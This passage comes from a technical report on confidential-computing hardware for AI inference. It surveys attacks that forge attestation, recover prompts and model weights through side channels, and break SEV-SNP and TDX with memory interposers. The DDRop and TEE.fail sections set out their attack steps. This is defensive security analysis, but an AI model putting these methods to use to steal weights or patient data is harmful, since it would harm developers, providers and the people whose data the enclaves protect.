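| StackWarp | 3.2, low, or 4.6, medium, depending on the edition | Microcode in July 2025 | Microcode 0xDE on EPYC 7003, 0x56 on 9004, 0x51 on 9005 |
| Fabricked | 5.9 | November and December 2025 | Firmware 0x1D and a mitigation flag on EPYC 7003, 0x1C on 9004, 0x5 on 9005 |
| Heckler and WeSee | None given; AMD calls them software bugs | Linux updates from 2024 | The hash of an image with a patched kernel |

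AMD's scores for Fabricked and StackWarp are low given what the attacks achieved. AMD scored both as having no effect on confidentiality, yet Fabricked let the host read a guest's memory and StackWarp exposed a private key. A developer who prioritized patches by score might leave the fixes for these two attacks until last.

Heckler and WeSee are easier for the customer to deal with, because the customer chooses the guest's kernel and doesn't have to wait for the provider.

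A key server that compared only version numbers would miss a flaw that allowed code execution in the Secure Processor's firmware. For this flaw, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* tells customers to check a flag in the report's platform information.

Customers also learn late which minimum attestation values to demand. AMD released the Fabricked patches to manufacturers by mid-December 2025 but disclosed the flaw in April 2026. It published its StackWarp bulletin in January 2026 but didn't add the attestation values until the end of February. Intel similarly distributed the fixes for Google's 2025 findings between September and December, and Swidowski and colleagues wrote that Intel would update what relying parties can check only after publication in February 2026.

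On Milan, the version numbers in an attestation report are no longer reliable if the host is malicious. Shen and Qin ran their own code on the Secure Processor by loading old firmware with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. AMD had blocked software from reading the secret S but not from writing to the fuses that store it, and the researchers worked out its value from the effects of their writes. Anyone who has S can calculate the signing key for every version and so forge a report that shows all the latest patches.

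AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first step a legacy attack that doesn't work on firmware released since the 2021 fix. The fix offers little protection if the host can reinstall the older firmware, as Shen and Qin assume it can. The attacker needs only control of the server's management software, not physical access.

Each chip has its own secret, but stealing one may be enough, because a key server that accepts any genuine AMD chip would also accept a report forged with the secret of a Milan server that the attacker had bought. Requiring a VLEK signature would stop this attacker but not a dishonest provider, because AMD relies on the compromised VCEK to deliver the VLEK to the chip. A developer who wants to protect model weights from the provider should refuse EPYC 7003 servers, whatever versions they report.

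## What a host can still learn by watching an AI workload run

Even on a fully patched server, the host can observe a guest from outside because it decides when the guest runs, supplies its memory, shares the processor's caches with it and carries its disk blocks and network packets. All of these leave traces that depend on what the guest is doing. For example, the serving software may look up each word of the hospital's prompt in a large table. The host can't read the prompt, but it can work out a word if it knows the table's layout and sees which part the guest accessed.

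Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), in *SNPeek*, compared how far the three designs limit this kind of watching. The table draws on their comparison.

| What the host watches | Finest detail | SEV-SNP | TDX | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages the guest uses | 4 kilobytes | Visible | Visible | Open in principle |
| Parts of the cache the guest uses | 64 bytes | Visible | Visible | Open in principle |
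| Changes in the guest's ciphertext | 16 bytes | Visible on Zen 3 and Zen 4; Zen 5 can hide them | Hidden from software | Hidden from software |
| Counts of instructions and branches | One event | Visible; Zen 5 can hide them | Guest can have its own counters | Depends on the chip |

On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can track which pages a guest uses by marking them as absent in its own page table. The guest faults when it touches one, and the hypervisor records the address, restores the page and waits for the next fault. On TDX, the hypervisor gets the same result by calling the TDX module to block and unblock pages. CCA may be harder to watch this way, because a Realm stops permanently if the host takes back a private page the Realm still needs.

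Caches give the host finer detail. The host fills part of a cache with its own data, lets the guest run, then times how long the data takes to load again. A slow load means the guest displaced the data. On TDX, the host can also time its reads of a trust domain's memory. These reads return only zeros, but *TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, showed that they take a different time if the guest has that memory in a cache.

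### Ciphertext that repeats

Suppose the guest copies a secret key that begins 0011, one bit at a time, into the same 16-byte block of memory, and the rest of the block stays the same. Deterministic encryption turns equal values at the same address into equal ciphertexts, so the host sees A, A, B, B. It can't decrypt A or B, but it knows that the key begins with either 0011 or 1100. If the host learns any one bit, it can tell which is correct, however long the key is.

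Constant-time code, the usual defence against side channels, doesn't prevent leaks through ciphertext. It runs the same instructions and accesses the same addresses whatever the secret is, but the values it writes still depend on the secret. Zhang and colleagues found that even oblivious RAM (ORAM), a data structure that hides which entry a program reads, can leak on SEV-SNP because its ciphertext repeats.

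SEV-SNP was open to this attack because the Reverse Map Table blocks the host's writes but not its reads. The hypervisor can copy a page's 256 encrypted blocks before the guest writes to it and compare them after. AMD's ciphertext hiding, available on Zen 5, stops host software from reading the blocks. The host can still track pages and caches, and a probe on the memory bus would still pick up repeated ciphertext. Zhang and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that KVM didn't yet support the feature. A Zen 5 server blocks these reads only if the provider's host software turns ciphertext hiding on, and guests on Zen 3 and Zen 4 have to vary the values they write.

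### Running the guest one instruction at a time

A page trace shows which pages the guest accessed, but only roughly when. For finer timing, the host can single-step the guest. *SEV-Step* (2023) showed that this works reliably on SEV-SNP and used it for a cache attack on Linux disk encryption, which a developer might use to protect the weights file. It also distinguished types of instruction by how long they took.

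SEV-SNP gives the guest a trusted clock, SecureTSC. According to *TrEEStealer* (2026), the guest can use it to detect unusually frequent interrupts. The guest can then stop, but the clock doesn't prevent the interrupts. *Obelix* (2025) found no proposed countermeasure to single-stepping for either AMD's or Arm's design.

The TDX guard described earlier runs a random number of extra instructions when it suspects single-stepping. *AEX-NStep* (2025) explains how the TDXdown attack defeated it. The host changed the processor's frequency, so the guard misjudged how much progress the guest had made. When the guard switched on, a cache side channel revealed exactly how many extra instructions it had run.

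The guard in version 1.5.06 of Intel's TDX module stopped the single-stepping attacks known at the time. *TDXploit* then made single-stepping possible again by using a second, attacker-controlled trust domain to recover the guard's internal state and predict what it would do. The attack counted steps with more than 99.99% accuracy, higher than without the guard. Swidowski and colleagues class such guards as defence in depth, an extra obstacle that security shouldn't depend on.

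Single-stepping is too slow for most large programs. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a task that normally took 0.46 milliseconds took 0.56 seconds with page tracking and 8.67 seconds when single-stepping was added. Attacks on language models therefore rely mainly on page and cache traces.

### Stealing weights

Repeated ciphertext reveals little about the weights themselves, but the guest keeps overwriting the intermediate results it computes from them. In *HyperTheft* (2024), Yuan, Liu and colleagues used repeats in those results to attack neural networks on AMD's SEV.

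The attacker trains small models of its own, records the pattern of repeating ciphertext as each one runs, and trains another network to turn such patterns into weights. Given a pattern from the victim model, this network produces weights for a substitute that performs the same task but isn't a copy. The attacker doesn't need to query the victim or know its structure.

The victim models were mostly image classifiers, with accuracy between 90% and 98%. Substitutes built from a single run were 77% to 97% accurate on tasks with two classes. With ten classes, one simple substitute was 68% to 73% accurate, but a vote among 11 of them reached 88% to 89%, and a vote among 21 reached 91% to 94%.

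Yuan and colleagues simulated the traces for the smaller networks because the single-stepping tool they wanted to use didn't work with current SEV-SNP firmware. For a larger vision model, they attacked only the attention layers. A substitute that sorts pictures into ten classes is also much simpler than a working copy of a language model with billions of weights.

Researchers have recovered more exact details from SGX enclaves. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports recovering a network's first-layer weights with an average error below 1%. In *DNN Latency Sequencing* (2026), Park, Kong and colleagues single-stepped enclaves to learn the number, type and settings of a model's layers, with 93.6% to 97.3% accuracy depending on the software library. Knowing the layers would help an attacker who then tried to steal the weights. Neither experiment used a confidential VM.

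The weights are more exposed if hostile code runs inside the guest. Zhang and colleagues studied private database lookups, statistics on many users' data and functions supplied by outsiders, not AI models. One of the outsiders' functions sent data to a cooperating hypervisor at 497 kilobits per second using only its choice of memory operations. At that speed, copying a 16-gigabyte model would take about three days, and a one-terabyte model about six months. A developer who lets plug-ins or customers' code run beside the model should prevent that code from reading the weights.

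### Recovering prompts from models on processors

Before a language model can process the hospital's prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a number for each. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, the lookup table is a set of short lists. A public formula assigns each piece of text to a list, and the tokenizer searches that list entry by entry until it finds a match. Hornetz and colleagues identified the tokens in a prompt inside a TDX guest by tracking which entries the tokenizer visited.

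The host must first find the table in the guest's memory by sending its own prompts and watching which pages the guest accesses. This took about six hours for Llama 3.2, and the result stays valid until the serving program restarts. After that, the host needs to watch the guest process each prompt only once. It needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights. The vocabulary is usually public, even for a private model built on an open one.

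The researchers ran one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 in a single-core guest on an Intel Xeon 6736P processor. After locating the table, they tested 500 short questions and 500 invented personal profiles.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of recovered questions to the originals | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
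| US Social Security numbers recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Full payment card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

A second language model cleaned up the recovered questions, but the figures for profiles include only exact matches in the raw output. Tokenizing a question while the host watched took 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 milliseconds with Gemma, delays a user would hardly notice.

*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) attacks a later step, in which the model computes with its weights. For any given token, many neurons output zero, and some serving programs save time by not reading those neurons' weights. Each neuron's weights take up 6 to 8 kilobytes, more than one page, so the host can tell from page faults which neurons were active. The host finds the weights in memory by noting when the guest reads the model file from disk and which pages the guest asks for next.

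The attacker also needs its own copy of the base model. It uses the copy to guess likely next words and keeps the first one that would activate the neurons it observed. By watching 100 neurons in the first layer, Jo and colleagues recovered prompts and answers from five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on a TDX guest with 16 virtual processors. The recovered text scored above 0.95 out of 1 for overlap with the original, and the attack slowed the guest by only 3.7% to 7.2%.

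Private fine-tuning didn't prevent the attack. When a small set of secret weights was added to the base model, the attack still scored at least 0.98 on four of the five models by watching 200 neurons. The attack works only on serving software that skips inactive neurons, and the researchers had to add that behaviour for two of the five models.

Other steps that depend on the text can leak too. *Spill The Beans* (2025) describes how a token's entry in the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, can show up in shared caches. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs the outputs of locally run models from cache traces.

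### What carries over to large models on GPUs

The tokenizer attack doesn't depend much on model size, because even a very large model needs a token table. Hornetz and colleagues argue that the attack would succeed even if a confidential GPU did all the inference, because tokenization usually happens on the CPU. They didn't test this. A commercial service that tokenizes many customers' prompts at once, on many cores, would probably produce traces that are harder to separate.

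Skipping neurons is less of a risk on GPUs, and Jo and colleagues accept that running the whole model on one would defeat their attack. Some services split the model between the GPU and the CPU to save GPU memory, so they also simulated moving the less active half of the neurons to the CPU. They could still recover the full text from three of the five models, while a fourth scored 0.90 and the last 0.03. Many large models activate only a few groups of weights, called experts, for each token. Keeping some experts in main memory might create a similar leak.

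There is little evidence about what a host can learn from the GPU itself. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers between an H100's driver and its control processor, and found that the largest ones took noticeably longer, which could let the host infer how much data was moving. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a timing channel between GPUs that share host memory. Neither study recovered a prompt from a confidential GPU. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically studied leaks from attention, the key-value cache or speculative decoding (guessing several tokens ahead to speed up answers) inside TEEs.

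The clearest evidence of leakage from large models comes from network traffic. Chat services usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each packet. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used these patterns to identify the topics of conversations with 28 models from major providers. For many of the models, they identified 5% to 20% of the conversations on a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, with no false alarms.

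Anyone who can see the encrypted traffic could attempt the attack, even without control of the server. A confidential VM doesn't prevent it, because the VM's packets leave through the host's network card. For the hospital, the topic of a conversation might be a patient's diagnosis. The attack doesn't recover the wording, though, so the names and numbers in a record are safer from it than from the tokenizer attack.

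### Defences and who has to provide them

AMD and Intel leave most of the work of preventing these leaks to the guest's software. AMD's response to the SEV-SNP research, in *SNPeek* (2026), is that all the demonstrated techniques are known and outside its threat model. AMD points to the Zen 5 features that hide ciphertext and performance counters, and otherwise advises constant-time code that avoids memory accesses that depend on secrets. Intel's response, in *TDXRay* (2026), is that software inside the guest can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance.

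The advice suits cryptographic libraries because they are small and specialists already write them this way. It is harder to apply to AI software, which gets much of its speed from skipping work that a particular input doesn't need. Zhang and colleagues consider constant-time code impractical for general programs and recommend defences designed for each workload.

| Defence | Cost | What remains exposed |
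|---|---|---|
| Token table with the same access pattern for every lookup | Each lookup takes about 50 to 370 times longer, but still only microseconds | Repeating ciphertext on SEV-SNP without ciphertext hiding |
| Reading all weights, including those of inactive neurons | Gives up as much as a twofold speed-up | The tokenizer |
| Shuffling the weights within an encrypted model file | Changes to the model file | An attacker who can send prompts can learn the new layout |
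| Padding packets to random sizes or adding extra packets | More network traffic | Some information about the topic |
| Sending several tokens together | The answer arrives in bursts | Some information about the topic |
| Watching for unusual interrupts and page faults | A monitor inside the guest | Data that leaks before the alarm |

The tokenizer is the best place to start, because protecting it takes little time compared with running the model. Hornetz and colleagues tested a lookup table of this kind for Llama 3.2's vocabulary. They measured its speed on a desktop processor rather than in a TDX guest, but for short prompts the model's own computation would still take far longer. Limiting entries to 16 bytes made the table faster and left out only 0.045% of the tokens in a large sample of text, while an 8-byte limit left out 10%. *OTRO* (2026) proposes another form of oblivious memory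 for the same purpose.

Only chip makers can remove some of the causes. Hornetz and colleagues suggest that Intel let a guest forbid the host from blocking its pages, since a guest that never migrates or gives up memory doesn't need that feature. They also propose keeping the host's and the guest's cache entries for the same address separate.

Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and several companies that run or build private AI services, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, in November 2025. The hospital can't install any of these defences in the developer's service, and it would need the source code or an auditor's report to find out whether the tokenizer hides its lookups and the service pads its traffic.

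## Attacks with physical access to the server

All the checks that keep a hypervisor out of private memory happen inside the processor, before data travels to the memory modules. Someone who can open the server can put a small circuit board called an interposer between a memory module and its slot, and use it to record or change the encrypted traffic. The older SGX design could detect such changes, but the server chips that run confidential VMs can't.

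### Why server chips lost freshness

The first SGX processors, made for desktop computers and later for small servers, protected their memory against replay. They kept a counter for each piece of protected memory and raised it on every write, so an old copy no longer matched. The counters did not all fit on the chip, so most were in ordinary memory, where an attacker could replay them too. The processor therefore protected them with a smaller set of counters, that set with an even smaller one, and so on. Only the top of this "integrity tree" had to fit on the chip.

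The tree slows a program down because a read from memory may also require the processor to fetch counters at several levels. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) considers two ways to protect more memory. Adding counters on the chip increases the protected memory only in proportion to their number. Adding a level to the tree multiplies it by eight, but the level takes up memory and adds another fetch. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel wanted to increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, a factor of 2,048, which would take four more levels.

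Intel dropped the integrity tree and relied on encryption, which adds only a small delay to each memory access, and on other checks that stop software from tampering with the memory. Johnson and colleagues' comparison lists no integrity or replay protection against hardware attackers for the new design, while the old one had both.

The same paper shows that Intel did protect against wiretapping where the overhead was low. In servers with two processors, Intel encrypted SGX traffic on the exposed link between them, with counters, integrity checks and replay protection. A link probably needs little more than a running count at each end, whereas memory needs a count for every line that might be read again later.

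TDX and SEV-SNP also lack freshness and use deterministic encryption. Almost all of the attacks below exploit these weaknesses. An attacker who only observes memory traffic can exploit the repeated ciphertext, and one who tampers with it can exploit the missing freshness to replay old data.

### From laboratory equipment to a $159 board

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues snooped on the memory traffic of SGX enclaves and used the unencrypted addresses to trace what a program was doing (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Their equipment cost around $170,000, which made it easy to dismiss such attacks as impractical, but later teams used far cheaper setups.

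| Attack | Year | Memory | Method | Equipment cost | Targets | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | DDR4 and DDR5 | Active, without an interposer | About $10 | SEV-SNP | Replayed guest memory and forged attestation |
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Passive interposer | Under $1,000 | SGX | Stolen attestation key |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Active interposer | Under €50 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Enclave data in plaintext; forged SEV-SNP measurement |
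| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Passive interposer | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Stolen key for SGX and TDX attestation; signing keys from an SEV-SNP guest |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | Active interposer | $159 in parts | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Forged TDX measurement; debug mode on a TDX guest; old data on SEV-SNP |

BadRAM tampered with a chip on the memory module, not with the memory bus. This chip reports the module's size to the processor at boot. The University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes* explains that the attackers changed the report so the module appeared larger than it was. The processor then used addresses for memory that didn't exist, and these led to the same cells as real addresses. On SEV-SNP, the host could write to a guest's page through the false address, bypassing the Reverse Map Table (RMP). Wilke, who worked on the attack, notes that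 SGX and TDX were protected because they check for such duplicate addresses at boot. AMD added a similar check to its firmware.

Battering RAM got past the boot-time check because its interposer passes addresses through correctly at first and redirects them only after a switch is flipped (The Hacker News, 2025). Server SGX encrypts all its enclaves with one key, so the researchers could copy ciphertext from a victim's enclave into their own and read it there. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, the researchers attacked SEV-SNP by recording the encrypted hash of a legitimate guest and putting it back while a malicious guest was starting. The Secure Processor then attested the malicious guest as legitimate.

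Without such redirection, WireTap recorded traffic that the attackers had slowed down and took 45 minutes to extract a server's SGX attestation key, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

Keysight wrote on 22 October 2025 that WireTap and Battering RAM did not directly apply to DDR5 memory or to TDX. Six days later, Intel and AMD published responses to TEE.fail, an attack that worked on both DDR5 and TDX.

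### How repeated ciphertext reveals a signing key

TEE.fail required control of the server's operating system as well as its memory bus, because the interposer could monitor only one of the server's memory channels. The attack used the operating system to put the target data on that channel, force it out of the processor's caches, and pause the program at the right moments.

Their target was a program that was signing a message with ECDSA, a common signature scheme. The signer has a private key *d* and picks a new secret number *k* for each message. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, and the second is

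s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Here *h* is the hash of the message and *n* is a public constant. Everyone can see *r*, *s* and *h*. Anyone who also learns *k* can solve for the private key:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n

One leaked *k* is therefore enough. To calculate *r*, the program multiplies a fixed point on a curve by *k*. To save time, it first computes a table of small multiples of the point, then works through *k* a few bits at a time and copies the matching table entry.

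The choice of entry is secret, although the entries themselves are not. Deterministic encryption gives each entry a ciphertext that the attacker can recognise. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of these ciphertexts, watched which one appeared at each step, and recovered *k* piece by piece. This gave them the key from a single signature, even though the code was constant-time.

### Passing attestation without any protection

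Intel certifies a key for each server, and that key is used to certify the server's attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. The researchers stole this key from a fully patched server that Intel's service rated up to date. With it, they could certify their own signing keys and sign any report they liked.

Such a forged report would pass the checks on the developer's key server. Its signature is valid, its certificates lead back to Intel, its firmware versions are current, and the attacker can set the measurement and nonce to the values the key server expects. The key server would then send the weights key to a program running on an ordinary machine, without any trusted domain. Intel can revoke a server's certificate, but only after someone finds out that its key has leaked.

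The same forgery also works against GPU attestation, although nobody broke the GPU itself. The researchers tested dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running packaged applications in TDX guests. They presented NVIDIA's attestation of a GPU in another computer as if it described their own, along with a forged TDX report identifying the software that is supposed to have checked the GPU. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. The hospital would receive correct-looking reports from a server on which the operator can read every prompt.

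Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says TEE.fail defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. For NVIDIA this is true only indirectly. An interposer on the server's main memory cannot read the weights inside a properly attested H100, but a customer can no longer be sure that the workload is running on an H100.

Protecting Intel's attestation key would not be enough either. The researchers showed this with an attack on Secret, a blockchain network that processes private contracts inside SGX enclaves. Every node holds the same master key. The researchers obtained it without the stolen Intel key, by using the interposer to read another key directly out of one node's enclave. A TDX guest that signs or decrypts with its own keys, such as the guest that holds the model weights, could be attacked in the same way.

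### How a dropped write breaks TDX

TEE.fail only observed traffic on the memory bus, and it had to slow the bus to do so. DDRop, which researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, actively interferes with that traffic at full DDR5 speed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that it is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

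DDR5's new command format blocks the address trick used in Battering RAM. DDRop instead makes a memory module discard a write and prevents the processor from detecting the loss. The old contents stay in place and decrypt normally because they are valid ciphertext for that address.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses this against the Secure EPT, the page table that the TDX module keeps for a trust domain's private memory. The attacker runs the hypervisor and starts its own trust domain.

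1. The attacker arranges for a page of memory to hold old ciphertext that will decrypt to page-table entries of its choice.
2. The hypervisor asks the TDX module to add that page to the page table of the attacker's trust domain.
3. The module writes empty entries to the page, as it always does for a new one. The interposer drops these writes.
4. The module now treats the page as an empty part of the table, but the processor reads the attacker's entries from it.
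5. Those entries let the attacker's trust domain reach any physical address on the server, including other customers' memory and the module's control structures.

The researchers say this works every time. It needs no bug in the victim's software because it uses the hypervisor's ordinary functions for supplying memory. What the attacker can do next depends on the integrity mode.

| Result on TDX | Logical integrity, the default | Cryptographic integrity |
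|---|---|---|
| Reading a victim's private memory | Shown | Not shown |
| Switching a victim into debug mode | Shown | Not shown |
| Forging the measurement of the attacker's own guest | Shown | Shown |

In the default mode, the attacker's trust domain can overwrite the control structure of the hospital's guest. Logical integrity records only whether a trust domain wrote each line of memory, so it doesn't detect writes from the attacker's trust domain. The attacker doesn't have the victim's key, so the overwritten data decrypts to noise, and each attempt has a 50% chance of turning on the debug setting. Fabricked relied on the same odds against SEV-SNP. Once debug mode is on, the hypervisor reads the guest's memory in plaintext through the TDX module, then restores the original ciphertext. The guest keeps running with no sign of tampering, and its attestation report is unchanged.

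With cryptographic integrity, a memory line written under another guest's key fails its check. This doesn't stop attackers from changing the control structure of their own trust domain, where the key matches. Researchers started a guest with a backdoor, replaced its recorded boot hash with that of a legitimate image, and requested a report. The TDX module returned a valid report containing the false hash.

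This second result matters more to the developer, because the key server would send the weights key to the impostor. Turning on cryptographic integrity therefore protects a guest that is already running, but not a secret that the developer is about to send. The operator, who is the attacker in this scenario, also controls the setting.

The $159 price covers the parts for one system in a batch of ten, but not the labour or research. However, the team has published the design and firmware, so a later attacker can skip most of the research.

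### What the attacks do to SEV-SNP

DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD SEV-SNP than on Intel, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, and De Meulemeester and colleagues claim to forge attestation only on TDX. One reason may be that the hypervisor already controls an SEV-SNP guest's second-level page table, so it gains nothing by corrupting that table.

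The attacker can still make an SEV-SNP guest read old data. If the hospital's guest overwrites "allowed" with "denied" on the list of clinicians, the interposer can drop the write, and the doctor keeps access. The RMP can't detect this because no other software has written to the page. The attacker has to drop the right write at the right moment.

AMD fares worse in the other experiments. Battering RAM forged the launch measurement on AMD servers with DDR4 memory, the EPYC 7003 series. TEE.fail succeeded on Zen 5 even with ciphertext hiding, which protects only against host software. Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential VM. If the hospital's connection relied on such a key, the operator could impersonate the guest.

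They didn't report stealing AMD's attestation key this way. AMD's Secure Processor signs attestation reports and has its own on-chip memory, which may keep the key off the memory bus. Intel's design is more exposed to this attack because its signing enclaves run on the main cores and use ordinary server memory.

### What can be inferred for Arm CCA

No published experiment has put an interposer on a CCA server. According to the BadRAM site, *Rogue Memory*, Arm's specification appears to require a check for duplicate addresses, but no hardware was available to test it on. Battering RAM showed that a check at boot doesn't catch an interposer that starts creating duplicate addresses later.

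A CCA chip whose maker chose deterministic encryption without freshness would probably be open to both kinds of attack. The method DDRop uses against TDX is a particular concern, because the RMM also builds its guests' page tables in ordinary memory and relies on its writes reaching it.

A chip without per-Realm encryption might be less secure than TDX against physical attacks. All its Realms share one encryption context, so data an attacker wrote in their own Realm could decrypt correctly in another customer's Realm, as ciphertext copied between SGX enclaves did in the Battering RAM attack. These are inferences from the design. A developer considering Cobalt 200 or Vera should ask the chip's maker how its memory controller detects old data.

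### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD have largely responded to interposer attacks by treating them as outside their threat models. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) announced no mitigations for Battering RAM because the attack lies outside the published threat model. AMD took the same position on TEE.fail four weeks later. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that the attack extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but leaves its earlier out-of-scope statement in place. SC Media reports that both companies take the same position on DDRop.

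Neither Intel nor AMD could patch its processors against attacks on the memory bus, even if it wanted to. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine, and they expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

AMD has not been entirely consistent in how it treats physical attacks. BadRAM requires access to a chip on the memory module, yet AMD published an advisory, accepted a CVE number and issued firmware updates, according to Eclypsium's *BadRAM-ifications*. Shen and Qin suggest that AMD has fixed selected attacks on the memory system because some require a less capable attacker than other physical attacks do, and a few are possible from software alone. BadRAM was also fixable in firmware.

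AMD and Intel disclosed these limits in advance. AMD's 2020 white paper excludes live attacks on the memory bus, and Intel's 2021 paper describes what its encryption can't do.

### Whether the customer still has to trust the operator

The marketing is harder to defend. Intel's 2021 paper, which removes the integrity tree, opens with cloud operators' wish to tell customers that they don't have to trust the operator. Less than four months after TEE.fail, Valamehr (2026) wrote for Intel in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* that the goal of TDX is to protect workloads even against "malicious insiders". Insiders at a cloud company may well have physical access to the servers. heise online's *BadRAM* gives Germany's electronic patient record as an example of the data that confidential computing is supposed to protect, which is similar to the hospital's case.

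The risk from these attacks depends on who the attacker is. A remote intruder who takes over the hypervisor can't install an interposer, and neither can an administrator who works remotely, unless someone inside the building helps. DDRop requires both control of the hypervisor and physical access to the memory modules, and at a large provider different people often hold these two kinds of access. *TEE Anchor* argues that tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better.

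The guards at a data centre work for the provider. If the provider is dishonest, or a government orders it to cooperate, one organisation controls the hypervisor, the firmware and the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that someone can install their interposer in minutes and that the rest of the attack runs in software. They also list tampering during delivery as a route, which doesn't need anyone at the provider. KU Leuven, where much of this research took place, says that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

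So the claim that the operator need not be trusted is too strong for TDX and SEV-SNP. The customer has to trust fewer of the operator's staff, and with less, but still relies on the operator to keep its machines free of physical tampering. That might be acceptable to the hospital, which can sue a provider that steals patient records. It is less acceptable to a developer whose model weights a foreign government wants, since a lawsuit won't get them back.

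Stolen attestation keys are a threat even when the provider is honest, because an attacker can buy a server, extract its key and use it to forge attestation reports. A key server that accepts only known machines would reject these reports. Intel advises customers to find out how a platform is physically protected, and says that the platform's owner can identify its machines by their certificates. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to check where machines are located or to keep lists of approved individual processors.

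## What protection costs in speed and money

On current GPUs, confidential mode reduces the throughput of well-tuned software by about 1% to 3%, but it can reduce the throughput of unmodified software by 30% to 40%. Most of the difference comes from how the software sends work to the GPU.

Published figures are hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. If each step takes 50% longer, the server produces 33% fewer tokens, so the same slowdown can be reported as either 50% or 33%. All throughput losses below are percentages of the unprotected machine's output.

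### Ordinary programs on SEV-SNP and TDX

A confidential VM adds performance overhead even without a GPU. Misono and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich measured this overhead on one server with an AMD EPYC 9654P and another with two Intel Xeon Platinum 8570s. They compared each confidential VM with an ordinary VM that ran on the same server with memory encryption turned off.

| Test | SEV-SNP | TDX |
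|---|---|---|
| Memory speed, average of 20 tests | 7.3% lower | 4.1% lower |
| Boot with 64 GB of memory | 15.0 seconds instead of 4.5 | 15.9 seconds instead of 3.2 |
| First use of 32 GB of memory | 28.1 seconds instead of 17.6 | 29.1 seconds instead of 15.2 |
| Handover to the hypervisor and back | 240% longer | 472% longer |
| Network throughput under heavy load | 21% lower | 60% lower |
| BERT language model on a large guest, no GPU | 16% lower | 18% lower |
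| The same model with idle polling | 2.3% lower | 4.3% lower |

Some of this overhead occurs only once. Accepting pages slows the guest's first use of memory, but the second use took about as long as in an ordinary VM.

Repeated handovers to the hypervisor slow programs down. When a program's threads wait for each other, their virtual processors go to sleep, and each sleep hands control to the hypervisor. The TDX guest running BERT, an older language model, called the hypervisor about 99,000 times a second. Idle polling avoids these handovers by keeping waiting processors busy in a loop, but the provider then can't use them for other customers.

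The two columns don't show which design is faster. An ordinary VM moved 302 gigabits a second over the network on the Intel server and 91 on the AMD server, so the Intel server had more speed to lose. When the ordinary VM on the Intel server had to copy its traffic through bounce buffers, as a confidential VM must, its speed fell by 57% even without TDX protection.

### Language models on the processor alone

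Chrapek and colleagues ran Meta's open Llama 2 model on Intel processors with built-in matrix units. On one processor, throughput in a TDX guest was 5.5% to 10.7% lower than on the same machine without virtualization. Part of that loss came from virtualization itself, because throughput was only 3.0% to 7.0% lower than in an ordinary VM.

On two processors, the loss rose to between 12% and 24%. The hardware encrypts traffic between the processors, and the host software did not follow instructions to keep a guest's data near the cores that used it. The 70-billion-parameter version, which needed both processors, missed the researchers' target of 200 milliseconds per word, about the speed at which people read.

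### Why confidential mode slows a GPU

Arithmetic on the GPU runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. The delays come from communication, which *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured in detail. Its authors work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in showing that the slowdown is small. They ran each test on a server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel Xeon 6767P, both with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode on and with them off.

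A model generates text in steps, each producing one new token for every request in the batch. During a step, the processor sends the GPU a series of commands, each of which starts one calculation. Sending a command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. The added time, about 12 microseconds, is the same whether the calculation is large or small.

Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of commands on the GPU as a CUDA graph and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the commands one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when one graph contained the whole step.

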